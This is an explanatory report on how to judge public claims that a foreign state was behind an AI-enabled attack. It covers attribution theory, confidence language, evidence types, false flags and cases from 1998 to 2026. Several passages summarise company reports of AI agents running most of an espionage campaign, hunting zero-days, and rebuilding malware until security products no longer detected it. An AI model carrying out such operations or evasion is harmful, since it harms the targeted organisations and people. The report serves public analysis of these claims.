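# Judging Public Claims That a Foreign State Was Behind an AI-Enabled Attack

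## What it means to attribute an attack in public

In computer security, attribution is a judgement about who is responsible for an attack. In a public attribution, a government, a company or someone else deliberately makes that judgement public by naming or describing the party they hold responsible. In December 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for hacking the film studio Sony Pictures, one of the earliest cases of a government openly accusing another of a cyberattack. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* describes how such accusations went from very rare to fairly routine in about five years.

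Companies that build AI models also began attributing attacks publicly in February 2024. People who use a model such as ChatGPT or Claude leave provider records of their prompts, outputs, account details, payments and network addresses. Using these records and tips from others, the companies say publicly that particular hackers, propagandists or surveillance outfits used their models, and often that a foreign state was behind them.

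### Three questions inside "who did it?"

"Who did it?" can mean which machine an attack came from, which person launched it, or which party is ultimately responsible. Lin separates these questions with an invented case in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, but someone has hijacked it through another computer in Greece. The person using the Greek computer is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior official in the FSB, Russia's security service. Ivan and Sergey had dinner two weeks before the intrusion. They did not talk about hacking, but Ivan mentioned that something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

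In Lin's example, investigators can trace the machines with log files, subpoenas and some luck, reaching Karen before they reach Greece. Showing that George was at the keyboard takes other evidence, since anyone might have stolen his password. Lin imagines a post in a private Chinese forum, eight days before the attack, in which George asks about security at the targeted site. Identifying George still doesn't settle who is responsible. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and there is no agreed convention for choosing among them. The choice requires a legal and political judgement as well as a factual one.

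An investigation can answer one question firmly and the next with less certainty. Lin's worked example is a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant on a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant's evidence about the machines was blocks of internet addresses belonging to providers in Shanghai, and keyboards set mostly to simplified Chinese. To identify the people, it traced email addresses across the web to several online personas. It was confident of the personas but much less so of the real names. It named the sponsor with high confidence as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location matched the group's. Mandiant conceded that another secret organisation might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

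In AI cases, investigators may start from an account instead of a machine. In July 2024 US authorities obtained control of two internet domains behind a network of fake social media personas. As CyberScoop reported, they traced the email addresses and phone numbers used to buy the domains to the lead developer of Meliorator, a software package that used AI to create the personas. The warrants allege that the work began in 2022 at the behest of the deputy editor-in-chief of RT, a Russian state news outlet. These claims connect the domains to a developer and an editor, but whether anyone in the Russian government gave an order is a separate question. The *state link* is the relation that an accuser claims between the attackers and a government, which can range from the government merely knowing about the attack to directly ordering it.

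Stopping too early can mean blaming the wrong country. In August 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said they were created and operated by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group employed by a company in Nanjing. This is a case of conventional hacking, but the three answers are clearly different. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group exploited devices in more than 130 countries, and that QTRouter sent attacks through infected devices so that they seemed to start there, sometimes close to the victim. The department alleged that the tools' main users were China's Ministry of State Security and its army. An investigator who had only the network address would have correctly identified the machine but not the sponsor.

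### Finding out, and telling others

In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Florian Egloff distinguishes *sense-making* from *meaning-making*. Sense-making, the focus of most writing on attribution, is the effort to establish what happened, usually by combining forensic data from the victim's systems with every kind of intelligence. Meaning-making is deliberate action to influence how others interpret the intrusion, and it includes public attribution. A government that has established what happened can keep quiet or complain privately to the other government. If it publishes instead, it wants the publication to have some effect.

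States make public accusations for different reasons. In the short term, Egloff argues, the accuser may want to disrupt a particular adversary. When the US National Security Agency and the FBI disclosed a piece of Linux malware belonging to the GRU, Russian military intelligence, they were telling the GRU "we see you", and the GRU had to find out how the operation had leaked and perhaps build new tools. Over a longer period, a state may want to establish which behaviour others will tolerate. Over an even longer period, accusations can help to build customary international law, as when Georgia called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty.

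Publicly blaming a state for an attack is a political act even when every word of the accusation is true. For example, after a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, Ukraine's security service soon blamed Russia, and security companies found technical links to earlier attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. Russia denied responsibility. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, later jointly blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied that too. The joint statement carried political weight that Ukraine's accusation had lacked, and Britain's attorney general said openly that part of the aim was to hold adversaries up to scrutiny.

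Egloff developed the distinction for states, but it also applies to companies. An AI firm that finds a hacker among its customers can close the account and say nothing. If it writes a public report, it also chooses which case to describe, when to publish and how firmly to name a government.

### Who accuses, and in what form

Governments, security firms and AI companies make most of the accusations this report covers. Victims sometimes make them too. In June 2016, the Democratic National Committee and the security firm CrowdStrike blamed two Russian espionage groups for intrusions into the committee's network, months before the US government made any official statement. University groups such as Citizen Lab also investigate, although Egloff regards them as exceptions and wants more of them.

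The resulting public record is lopsided. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) analysed attributions up to March 2020 and found that the US government and US companies were the most frequent accusers. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were accused in 75% of cases. The data came from an English-language tracker, and Egloff notes that threat intelligence companies, most of them in Western countries, rarely expose Western operations. The four states may well be very active, but the 75% is their share of accusations, and nobody knows how it compares with their share of attacks.

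Governments can attribute an attack through several channels, and the choice affects what it commits them to. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) found that states use political statements, technical publications, criminal law and economic sanctions, and that practice varies between countries and over time. An indictment names people and describes acts that prosecutors may have to prove in court. A joint advisory puts several governments' reputations behind one account. A leak to the press commits nobody, because no official has signed it and the government can drop the story later.

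Company reports also vary a good deal. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, observed that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, included indicators of compromise in its September 2026 report, while its rival OpenAI did not in similar reporting. These indicators are technical traces, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can look for in their own systems.

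A government may make the same accusation in several forms over time. In the Sony case, the FBI began with a short official statement, which President Obama backed the same day. Many security specialists thought it gave too little evidence. In January 2015 the FBI's director added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to mask their real internet addresses, and in 2018 prosecutors filed a detailed criminal complaint against a North Korean citizen. Egloff concludes that the evidence released early on weakened the government's case because critics could find other explanations for the specific data. He is writing about persuasion, though, and a reader who wants to test the claim is still better off with specific data than with none.

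### What counts as an AI-enabled attack

In this report, an AI-enabled attack is a hacking, influence or surveillance operation in which the attackers used an AI system for at least one step. The definition covers both a spy who has a chatbot correct the grammar of one email and software that breaks into a ministry without supervision, so readers learn very little from the label until they know what the AI did.

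At the low end, AI serves as an adviser. The attacker asks questions and acts on the answers, as when a North Korean group asked a language model to explain a publicly known flaw in Microsoft software. AI serves as a tool when its output goes into the operation itself. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names used an AI application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. In both roles, a person carries out the attack. At the high end, AI serves as an operator and carries out most steps itself. It scans the target, writes the code, runs it, checks the result and tries again, while people step in occasionally.

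Sources differ on how common the operator role is. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that most malicious use of AI still involved producing text, code or media, while humans controlled objectives and targets. It had seen early experiments with agents, which are models that carry out chains of steps by themselves, but not at scale. Six months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations in which AI mostly executed or directed the work. In one, agents checked whether security products had detected a group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

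The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Models improved quickly in those six months, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse. Neither company reports the share of misuse in which AI did most of the work.

The operator role also makes it harder to tell which state was behind an attack. Investigators used to take a large, skilled campaign as a hint of government backing. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal, because it saw a lone hacktivist and a state espionage operator each sustain campaigns against many victims.

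### AI attributions from 2024 to 2026

The series begins on 14 February 2024 with two posts that OpenAI and Microsoft published together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) used Microsoft's code names for five groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia.

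The groups had made modest use of the models. Forest Blizzard researched satellite communication and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet looked for experts on Asian defence issues and drafted text that it could use in phishing (deceptive emails). Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies, as one might with a search engine. All five groups also used the models for help with code. In the terms above, AI was an adviser and occasionally a tool. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) compared AI to "another productivity tool" and reported no significant attacks that used the models Microsoft was monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work.

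Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to states, when the investigation began. It observed activity from infrastructure it associated with known groups and passed the leads to OpenAI, which looked for matching use of its own platform. So the link to a government came mainly from Microsoft's earlier work, and OpenAI's records mostly showed what the account holders did with the models. Neither post prints the prompts or network addresses that tied an account to a group.

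The claims also differ in how closely they tie each group to a state. Microsoft linked Forest Blizzard to a numbered unit of Russian military intelligence, assessed that Crimson Sandstorm was "connected to" Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and called the Chinese groups just "state-affiliated". OpenAI applied "state-affiliated" to all five groups in its headline, so a reader who saw only the headline would have missed these differences.

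Later statements widened both the list of accusers and the kinds of misuse:

- 30 May 2024: OpenAI announced, in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), that it had closed accounts linked to covert influence campaigns. It saw no significant growth in their audiences as a result of its services.
- July 2024: the United States, the Netherlands and Canada issued a joint advisory on Meliorator and blamed "affiliates of RT".
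- February 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covered an apparent surveillance operation and a campaign of anti-American articles in Spanish. The company wrote that those responsible "appear to originate from China", which is a claim about place and leaves the government out.
- 13 November 2025: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002, of having Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's name for a group it has seen misusing AI.
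- March 2026: Microsoft published its account of North Korean IT workers and other groups.
- June 2026: the Five Eyes governments warned that advanced AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months, as Martin recounts. This was a forecast about capabilities.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic published cases from seven areas of misuse, including a Russian-speaking espionage operation against Ukrainian and European targets. The company also accused Chinese AI firms of distillation, here the covert training of their own models on Claude's outputs, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

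### The observer's problem

In nearly all these cases the accuser holds the evidence. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are the only ones who can search their own logs, and governments hold back material that would expose their sources and methods. Outsiders see only what the accuser chose to release and cannot demand the rest.

Accusers also have their own reasons to go public. Egloff points to companies' commercial incentives and governments' political ones, and thinks that together these give the public reason to doubt that the published cases are representative. The radio station WDBO noted that when Anthropic's September 2026 report came out, the company was planning to list its shares that autumn. The planned listing is not evidence that anything in the report is wrong.

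Staying silent about an attack also has drawbacks. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, pointed out that the public knew of these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. In remarks that Martin quotes, he warned that companies will stop disclosing such cases if nobody rewards or requires it. Agranovich works in the industry and has an interest in how people receive its reports, but he is clearly right that the public depended on Anthropic, because outsiders would have had very little to examine without its account.

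## Step one: separating the claims inside an accusation

Outsiders cannot make an accuser hand over evidence, but they can work out exactly what the accuser has claimed. Take an invented headline: "Chinese state hackers used AI to break into fifty organisations." It contains four claims:

- The attack happened, on the stated scale.
- AI did a stated share of the work.
- Particular people carried it out.
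- A particular state stood behind them.

Each claim can be true or false separately, except that if the accuser has identified the wrong people, the claim about the state usually fails too. The AI claim doesn't depend on who carried out the attack. A military unit could have done everything reported with ordinary hacking tools, and a teenager with no government backing could have used a chatbot for most of the work.

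Intelligence analysts were separating claims in this way long before cyberattacks. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that its owners might add it to their network of strategic bases. The photographs show the runway. The military purpose is a strong inference, and the last statement is a guess about what someone may decide later.

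Sometimes the audience joins claims that the speaker kept separate. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes an October 2012 speech by the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta. Panetta discussed the Shamoon virus, which had struck the Saudi state oil company, and a few paragraphs later said that Iran was trying to use cyberspace to its advantage. He did not explicitly link the two, but much of the international press took the speech as an accusation against Iran.

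The claim about AI usually needs splitting again, because an accuser may mean that a model was involved in certain steps, that it did a certain share of the work, or that it made a difference to the outcome. Anthropic calls that difference "uplift" and looks for it in an attacker's speed, scale and depth. In its September 2026 report, the company also wrote that GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking group that spied on Ukrainian and European targets, used AI "at every point in their operations". This means AI was involved at each stage, but not how much of the work it did. In another case, criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". That is a claim about share, but it doesn't specify how the work was measured, and counting commands could give a different figure from counting decisions. A reader can't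 learn from either statement how the attackers would have done without AI.

### From "how" to "who ordered it"

Rid and Buchanan developed their Q Model partly through interviews and focus groups with working investigators. The Q refers mainly to the questions investigators ask. The model has three levels of analysis and a final communication stage.

At the *tactical* level, investigators ask how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in, what code ran and which servers controlled it. Data from the machines can answer some of these questions directly. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors said the hackers' control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched office hours in Shanghai. In AI cases, provider records are most useful at this level, because prompts show what a user asked the model to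 do.

At the *operational* level, analysts ask what kind of attack this was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. They combine the technical findings with other information, such as the political situation, and test competing explanations. Building Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required detailed knowledge of one centrifuge model and access to machines of that type for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably no group outside government, and few governments, could have tested it.

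At the *strategic* level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who is responsible and why they did it. They are also supposed to challenge the conclusions they receive. If the stakes are high enough, they may have a separate team repeat the whole investigation.

*Communication* is the choice of what to tell the public and how to word it. Rid and Buchanan count it as part of attribution because other researchers may add evidence once a case is public, and because the attackers' reaction can be revealing.

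Certainty usually declines as analysts move from how an attack was carried out to who ordered it, because there is less direct evidence at each step. Log files can show which flaw an intruder exploited, but they rarely show a motive and almost never contain an order from a ministry, so analysts have to rely more on context and assumptions. Extra technical detail doesn't solve this, and a company can publish forty pages on a piece of malware without learning any more about who sponsored the attack.

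Confidence often falls from one claim to the next, but not always. In its APT1 report, Mandiant was more confident about the army unit than about the hackers' real names. An intelligence service that intercepts an order may know the sponsor before anyone has found the malware.

In June 2014, Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, showed what it can take to connect people to a state. He used registration data to link a hacker's online name, "cpyy", to a real person, who had an online photo album with a folder called "office". Details in the pictures, including military hats and buildings, led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing but note that security firms disagree about the value of research into online personas.

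Investigators who lack such evidence may fall back on assumptions about nationality or religion. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that a few local Shia activists were behind Shamoon. The officials might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if no evidence connected the activists to Tehran. Readers can make the same mistake when they hear that a hacker is Chinese or Russian.

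*Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*, a guide for analysts from the security firm DomainTools, classifies attributions by how specific they are. *Behavioural attribution* groups attacks by shared techniques without naming anyone. *Primary attribution* identifies the organisation or person responsible. *General attribution*, such as "linked to China", comes in between, and DomainTools doubts its value because it treats a whole country as one actor with one set of motives. A diplomat may still need to know the country, but can't tell from "linked to China" whether to complain about an army unit, a contractor or a gang.

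DomainTools also warns that attributions weaken as people reuse them. An indictment may firmly connect a group to a government, but only for the acts it covers, and the connection is less certain when analysts tie later activity to the same group. In the case of GTG-20006, Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", which is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Much of the link to the Russian state therefore depends on other people's earlier work, and on whether GTG-20006 really is the same group.

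### How close was the government?

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argues that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who did it. He thinks analysts suffer from "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot judge which nation was responsible until forensics has identified the attacking machines. He would start from the top and hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. To make the blame proportionate, he proposed a spectrum of state responsibility with ten categories:

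| Category | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing |
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders, who run the attack themselves |
| State-shaped | Gives those outsiders some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the outsiders, for example by suggesting details |
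| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

The spectrum helps show how little some common phrases commit an accuser to. "State-sponsored" implies at least some support, so it starts at state-shaped, but writers use it for everyone from subsidised contractors to serving officers. "State-nexus" means only that there is a connection. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, uses the term in *Hand and Glove* for 29% of the operations in a European database of cyber incidents. SWP also sees signs that the divide between state and non-state hackers is collapsing, which may be one reason analysts like a vague term.

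"Aligned" is weaker still. It describes interests or targets, and a hacker can serve a government's interests without the government knowing, or while its police are looking for him. The word alone fits every category in the table. "Likely with government awareness" means only that the government probably knew about the attack. A government that knows about an attack may be ignoring it, encouraging it or trying to stop it.

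International law holds states responsible for only part of the spectrum. Under a test published by Australia and reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, a state is responsible for what its own organs do and for non-state hackers under its "direction or control". State-ordered attacks would meet that test. Attacks that a government merely ignored or encouraged generally would not, although Healey wants governments to answer for those too. A drawback of his approach is that Greece would get some of the blame in Lin's example of the hijacked computers, because one of the machines was there.

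### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, sets out a scale for words of probability in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. "Likely" or "probably" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. A "roughly even chance" is 45 to 55%, and the ranges for "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "almost no chance" mirror the likely ones. So an analyst who writes that a government was "likely" responsible may think there is up to a 45% chance that it wasn't.

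A confidence level measures how good the basis for the judgement is, rather than how likely the judgement is to be true. Analysts consider the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and their own understanding of the subject. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

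ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution defines confidence levels in terms similar to legal standards of proof. High confidence means that the evidence as a whole is beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps.

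In practice, agencies apply these levels less uniformly than the definitions suggest. A paper by the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU), written around 2019 and released in 2024, found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them stressed the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. NIU also noted that likelihood and confidence are hard to keep separate. It said that calling an invasion "almost certain" while expressing low confidence in that judgement is nonsensical, because poor evidence cannot support near-certainty.

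Many official accusations don't use the scale. Rupp and Paulus found that the governments they studied gave a level of confidence or likelihood only a few times. ICD 203 exempts purely law enforcement information, so readers cannot assume that its percentages apply to an indictment or an FBI press release.

The directive doesn't bind companies either, though some publish their own methods. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, for instance, describes how the security firm scores evidence, tests for bias and keeps a new cluster of attacks in a temporary stage before giving it a final name. If a company has published no standard, "high confidence" might mean that its analysts ruled out every alternative, or that the activity closely resembled that of a group they already knew. It might also describe their certainty about the account holders more than about any government. In November 2025,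 Anthropic said with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, and in September 2026 it called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

It is therefore worth checking which of the four claims a confidence phrase covers. The accusation as a whole is also true only if every claim in it is true. Suppose an accuser thinks it very likely that it has identified the right people, and likely that, if so, a government directed them. Multiplying the ranges for those two phrases gives a probability between 44 and 76% that both claims are true. At the low end, a headline that blames the government is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the accuser sounded fairly confident.

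### GTG-10007: espionage without a named sponsor

A report can describe an operation in detail without asserting a state link, as Anthropic's September 2026 report does with GTG-10007. Anthropic calls it "a sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

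The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It had Claude search security products for zero-days, flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and one automated process found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule, some of it from US military websites. Another process summarised and scored this material in the style of intelligence reports and sent the digests to a distribution portal.

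All this looks like the work of a spy agency, but Anthropic says the operators focused their hands-on efforts "exclusively" on victims in China. It also reports that they retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both statements can be true if AI agents took those records with little human involvement, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

Anthropic comes closest to alleging a state link when it says the public material the group harvested was "aligned with state intelligence priorities". This phrase describes what the group collected but doesn't identify who wanted it. In its account of the case, the company mentions no ministry, order or payment and does not call the group state-sponsored. Anthropic makes a detailed claim about AI and a fairly specific claim about the people, but no claim about a state.

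Several explanations fit the published facts. The operators may have worked for a government contractor, sold their findings to anyone who would pay, or built up a portfolio to impress employers. The distribution portal suggests they expected someone to read the digests, which is some evidence of a customer. The Chinese victims make it less likely that the group was simply spying abroad on orders, though governments also spy at home. The case could fall almost anywhere from state-prohibited to state-ordered on Healey's spectrum. Anthropic did not attribute the hacking to the Chinese state, so anyone who describes it that way is adding a claim.

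Retelling can also make an operation sound more amateurish than the accuser described. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributed the operation to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic had described a larger group that included two undergraduates. CyberScoop also called GTG-20006 "Russian-aligned", where Anthropic had written that its methods and targets were "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". Readers need the accuser's own wording to know what was claimed.

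### When the state is named and the role of AI is disputed

Conversely, an accuser can name a state firmly while the role of AI is in doubt. In a hypothetical theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, the police blame a foreign government's hackers, and newspapers call it an AI-enabled attack.

A security expert then objects that the only AI involved was the exchange's own customer-service tool, which the hackers took over, and that the other steps needed no AI.

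This objection concerns how much AI mattered. It doesn't weaken the accusation against the government, whose hackers could have carried out an almost entirely conventional theft. Likewise, if the police had named the wrong country, the attackers would still have taken over the tool. The objection also corrects the impression, easily given by the phrase "AI-enabled attack", that the hackers brought a powerful model of their own. This difference affects where the evidence is likely to be. If attackers use their own accounts with an AI company, its records show what they asked for, but if they take over a tool inside the victim's network, the most useful records may be the victim's.

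## Step two: checking the published evidence

Once a reader has separated the claims in an accusation, the next step is to check what evidence the accuser has published for each and ask who else could have left the same traces. Investigators have relied on much the same kinds of clues since the 1990s. AI cases also involve records held by AI companies, which step three covers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

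*Infrastructure* is the servers, domains and internet addresses from which attackers run an operation. Setting it up takes money and effort, so even well-funded groups reuse it. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), then researchers at the security firm Kaspersky, consider reuse often the most telling sign that a known group has returned. Their paper, *Wave your false flags!*, collects real attempts to mislead investigators. Rid and Buchanan point out that a rented server may lead to registration details and logs, and one the attackers own may lead to their location. A hijacked machine may lead only to another victim. Attackers can easily fake their location. A group called Cloud Atlas, whom researchers thought were probably Russian speakers, worked through hacked home routers that made it seem to be mostly in South Korea.

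*Malware code* can link two attacks if few people have access to it. Stuxnet and a later spying program, Duqu, shared key modules that were not in general circulation, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Widely available tools are much weaker evidence. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, notes that the attacks on the Saudi state oil company in 2012 and Sony in 2014 both used a disk-wiping tool called RawDisk, though most analysts blame Iran for the first attack and North Korea for the second.

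Forgers can easily add text to a program. The makers of Duqu 2.0, an updated version of Duqu, included the phrase "ugly.gorilla", the online name of a Chinese army officer indicted by the United States. Copying a program's underlying structure is much harder. The officer's unit would have needed the original Duqu source code to build the new version, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade dismiss the idea that the unit had it.

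*Working hours and language* can suggest an attacker's region. CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because the attackers had mostly compiled their software (turned it into a working program) during Russian office hours. But Moscow shares a time zone with Istanbul and Baghdad, and anyone can alter a timestamp or work at night. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake, yet investigators use them widely. Language clues are also easy to plant, although convincing slang takes some skill. Kaspersky's researchers suspected that native Spanish speakers had written the Careto malware, partly because it contained an abbreviated Spanish curse. The Cloud Atlas attackers left Arabic and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen" in their BlackBerry malware and Hindi in the Android version, which may have been a joke on investigators or the result of borrowing code.

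*Targeting* is harder to fake, because the attackers must spend time breaking into places that hold the information they pretend to want. One spyware program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests a government customer. The inference fails if the hackers work for hire. A group called Wild Neutron attacked law firms, property companies, Bitcoin businesses and a jihadist web forum, and researchers concluded that it probably took orders from several clients. Some targets are so attractive that several governments spy on them at once.

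*Mistakes by operators* produce some of the best public evidence. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on the software that hid his internet address. An attacker can stage a mistake, but it is hard to fake one that leads to a real person with years of ordinary online history.

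*Human and signals intelligence*, from informants and intercepted communications, is the most direct way to learn who gave an order. In the late 1990s, hackers stole data from US military and research networks in a campaign called Moonlight Maze. Investigators combined computer logs with both kinds of intelligence. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Outsiders can rarely inspect such evidence, so they depend on the accuser's honesty as well as its skill.

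Political context can narrow the list of suspects when technical evidence can't identify the attacker. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, accepts that an attack's political aims often point to the attacker, but notes that several states may share those aims. He thinks deterrence can still work, because a victim can threaten interests that all the suspects have in common. That doesn't help a reader judge an accusation against one named state. Context can also help a forger who wants to frame a country's obvious enemy, because the country will probably suspect that enemy already.

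Whether the clues are independent matters more than how many there are. One forger can easily plant a foreign word, a false timestamp and a misleading address, so all three together deserve little more weight than any one of them. An intercepted message and a reused server are much more persuasive together, because a forger would have had to arrange them separately.

### False flags before AI

One of the two main ways attackers have hidden behind others is by inventing a group of activists. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade found that the hackers behind the Sony attack did this repeatedly. "IsOne" took credit for hitting a South Korean newspaper in 2012, the "New Romantic Cyber Army Team" and the "WhoIs Team" for attacks on South Korean institutions in 2013, and the "Guardians of Peace" for the Sony attack. None of these groups had a visible history before its attack. Real activist groups usually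 do, so a newly created one is a reason for suspicion.

Attackers can also frame a real group. In November 2012, investigators were closing in on Turla, a hacking group that most researchers link to Russia, inside a European victim's network. Turla used its own malware to install a rare Chinese program called Quarian, then removed its own tools. Quarian contacted servers in Beijing that Turla did not control. The victim's investigators spent many hours on it and assumed that a Chinese group had attacked them. Because everything they found was authentic Chinese malware, testing its authenticity would not have exposed the trick, and they needed to find out how it had got onto the network.

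A false flag can succeed even if intelligence agencies recognize it. The Cipher Brief suggests that the aim is often to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. But someone can raise the possibility of a false flag against any accusation, so it is a weak objection unless it identifies which clues the attackers forged and explains how they could have done it.

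### Four grades of published evidence

Accusers differ greatly in how much they let others check. The following scale is this report's own and has no official standing:

1. *Bare assertion.* The accuser names a culprit but gives no reasons, or says only that secret intelligence supports the claim.
2. *Described reasoning.* The accuser explains what evidence it has and how this leads to the culprit, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence.
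3. *Checkable indicators.* The accuser publishes indicators of compromise, malware samples or other material that outsiders can examine.
4. *Outsider-tested evidence.* People independent of the accuser have examined the material and reported whether it supports the claim.

The grades measure how far the public can check a claim, and a claim with a low grade may still be true. Each part of an accusation needs its own grade, since a company can publish file fingerprints for a piece of malware but publish no evidence for its claim that a ministry paid for it. Readers often give the whole accusation the grade of its best-documented part, especially when the technical appendix is long.

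A government's accusation against another country stays at grade one until someone checks the evidence, even if ten newspapers report it.

### Five cases and how they turned out

#### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least eleven unclassified US military systems while Washington was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf for a possible conflict with Iraq. Part of the trail ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Many military officials suspected an Iraqi attack. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, as saying that after about a week they thought it was "probably hackers". They could not be sure, because part of the trail was overseas.

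Investigators obtained nine court orders to follow the intruders while keeping them busy with worthless downloads, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. An FBI memo held by the National Security Archive says that evidence from a court-ordered wiretap helped agents get a warrant for the homes of two Californian teenagers, who confessed and gave information about an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. The Justice Department then said there was no sign of a state-sponsored campaign, according to *Pentagon Hacker Exposed by Justice Department* (1998).

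The Pentagon had not publicly accused Iraq, so this was a near miss. If it had published its early suspicions and the reasons for them, the accusation would have reached grade two. The address in the Emirates and the military build-up were both real, but they wrongly suggested that Iraq was responsible.

#### Sony Pictures, 2014

The case against North Korea that the FBI published on 19 December 2014 is grade two. The FBI wrote that the data-wiping malware had links to other malware that North Koreans had developed, and that it could not share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

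Some specialists who doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony thought the hackers' messages read as if a Russian speaker had written them, and others suspected Sony's own employees. The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) collected statements from the security firm Norse, whose chief, Sam Glines, told CNN that the North Koreans were "unequivocally" not responsible. Another Norse executive blamed disgruntled employees. Alexander Klimburg, a cybersecurity scholar, wrote in The National Interest's *America Has a Much Bigger Cyber Problem on Its Hands* (2015) that many doubters knew the government had intelligence far beyond computer forensics and still would not take its word.

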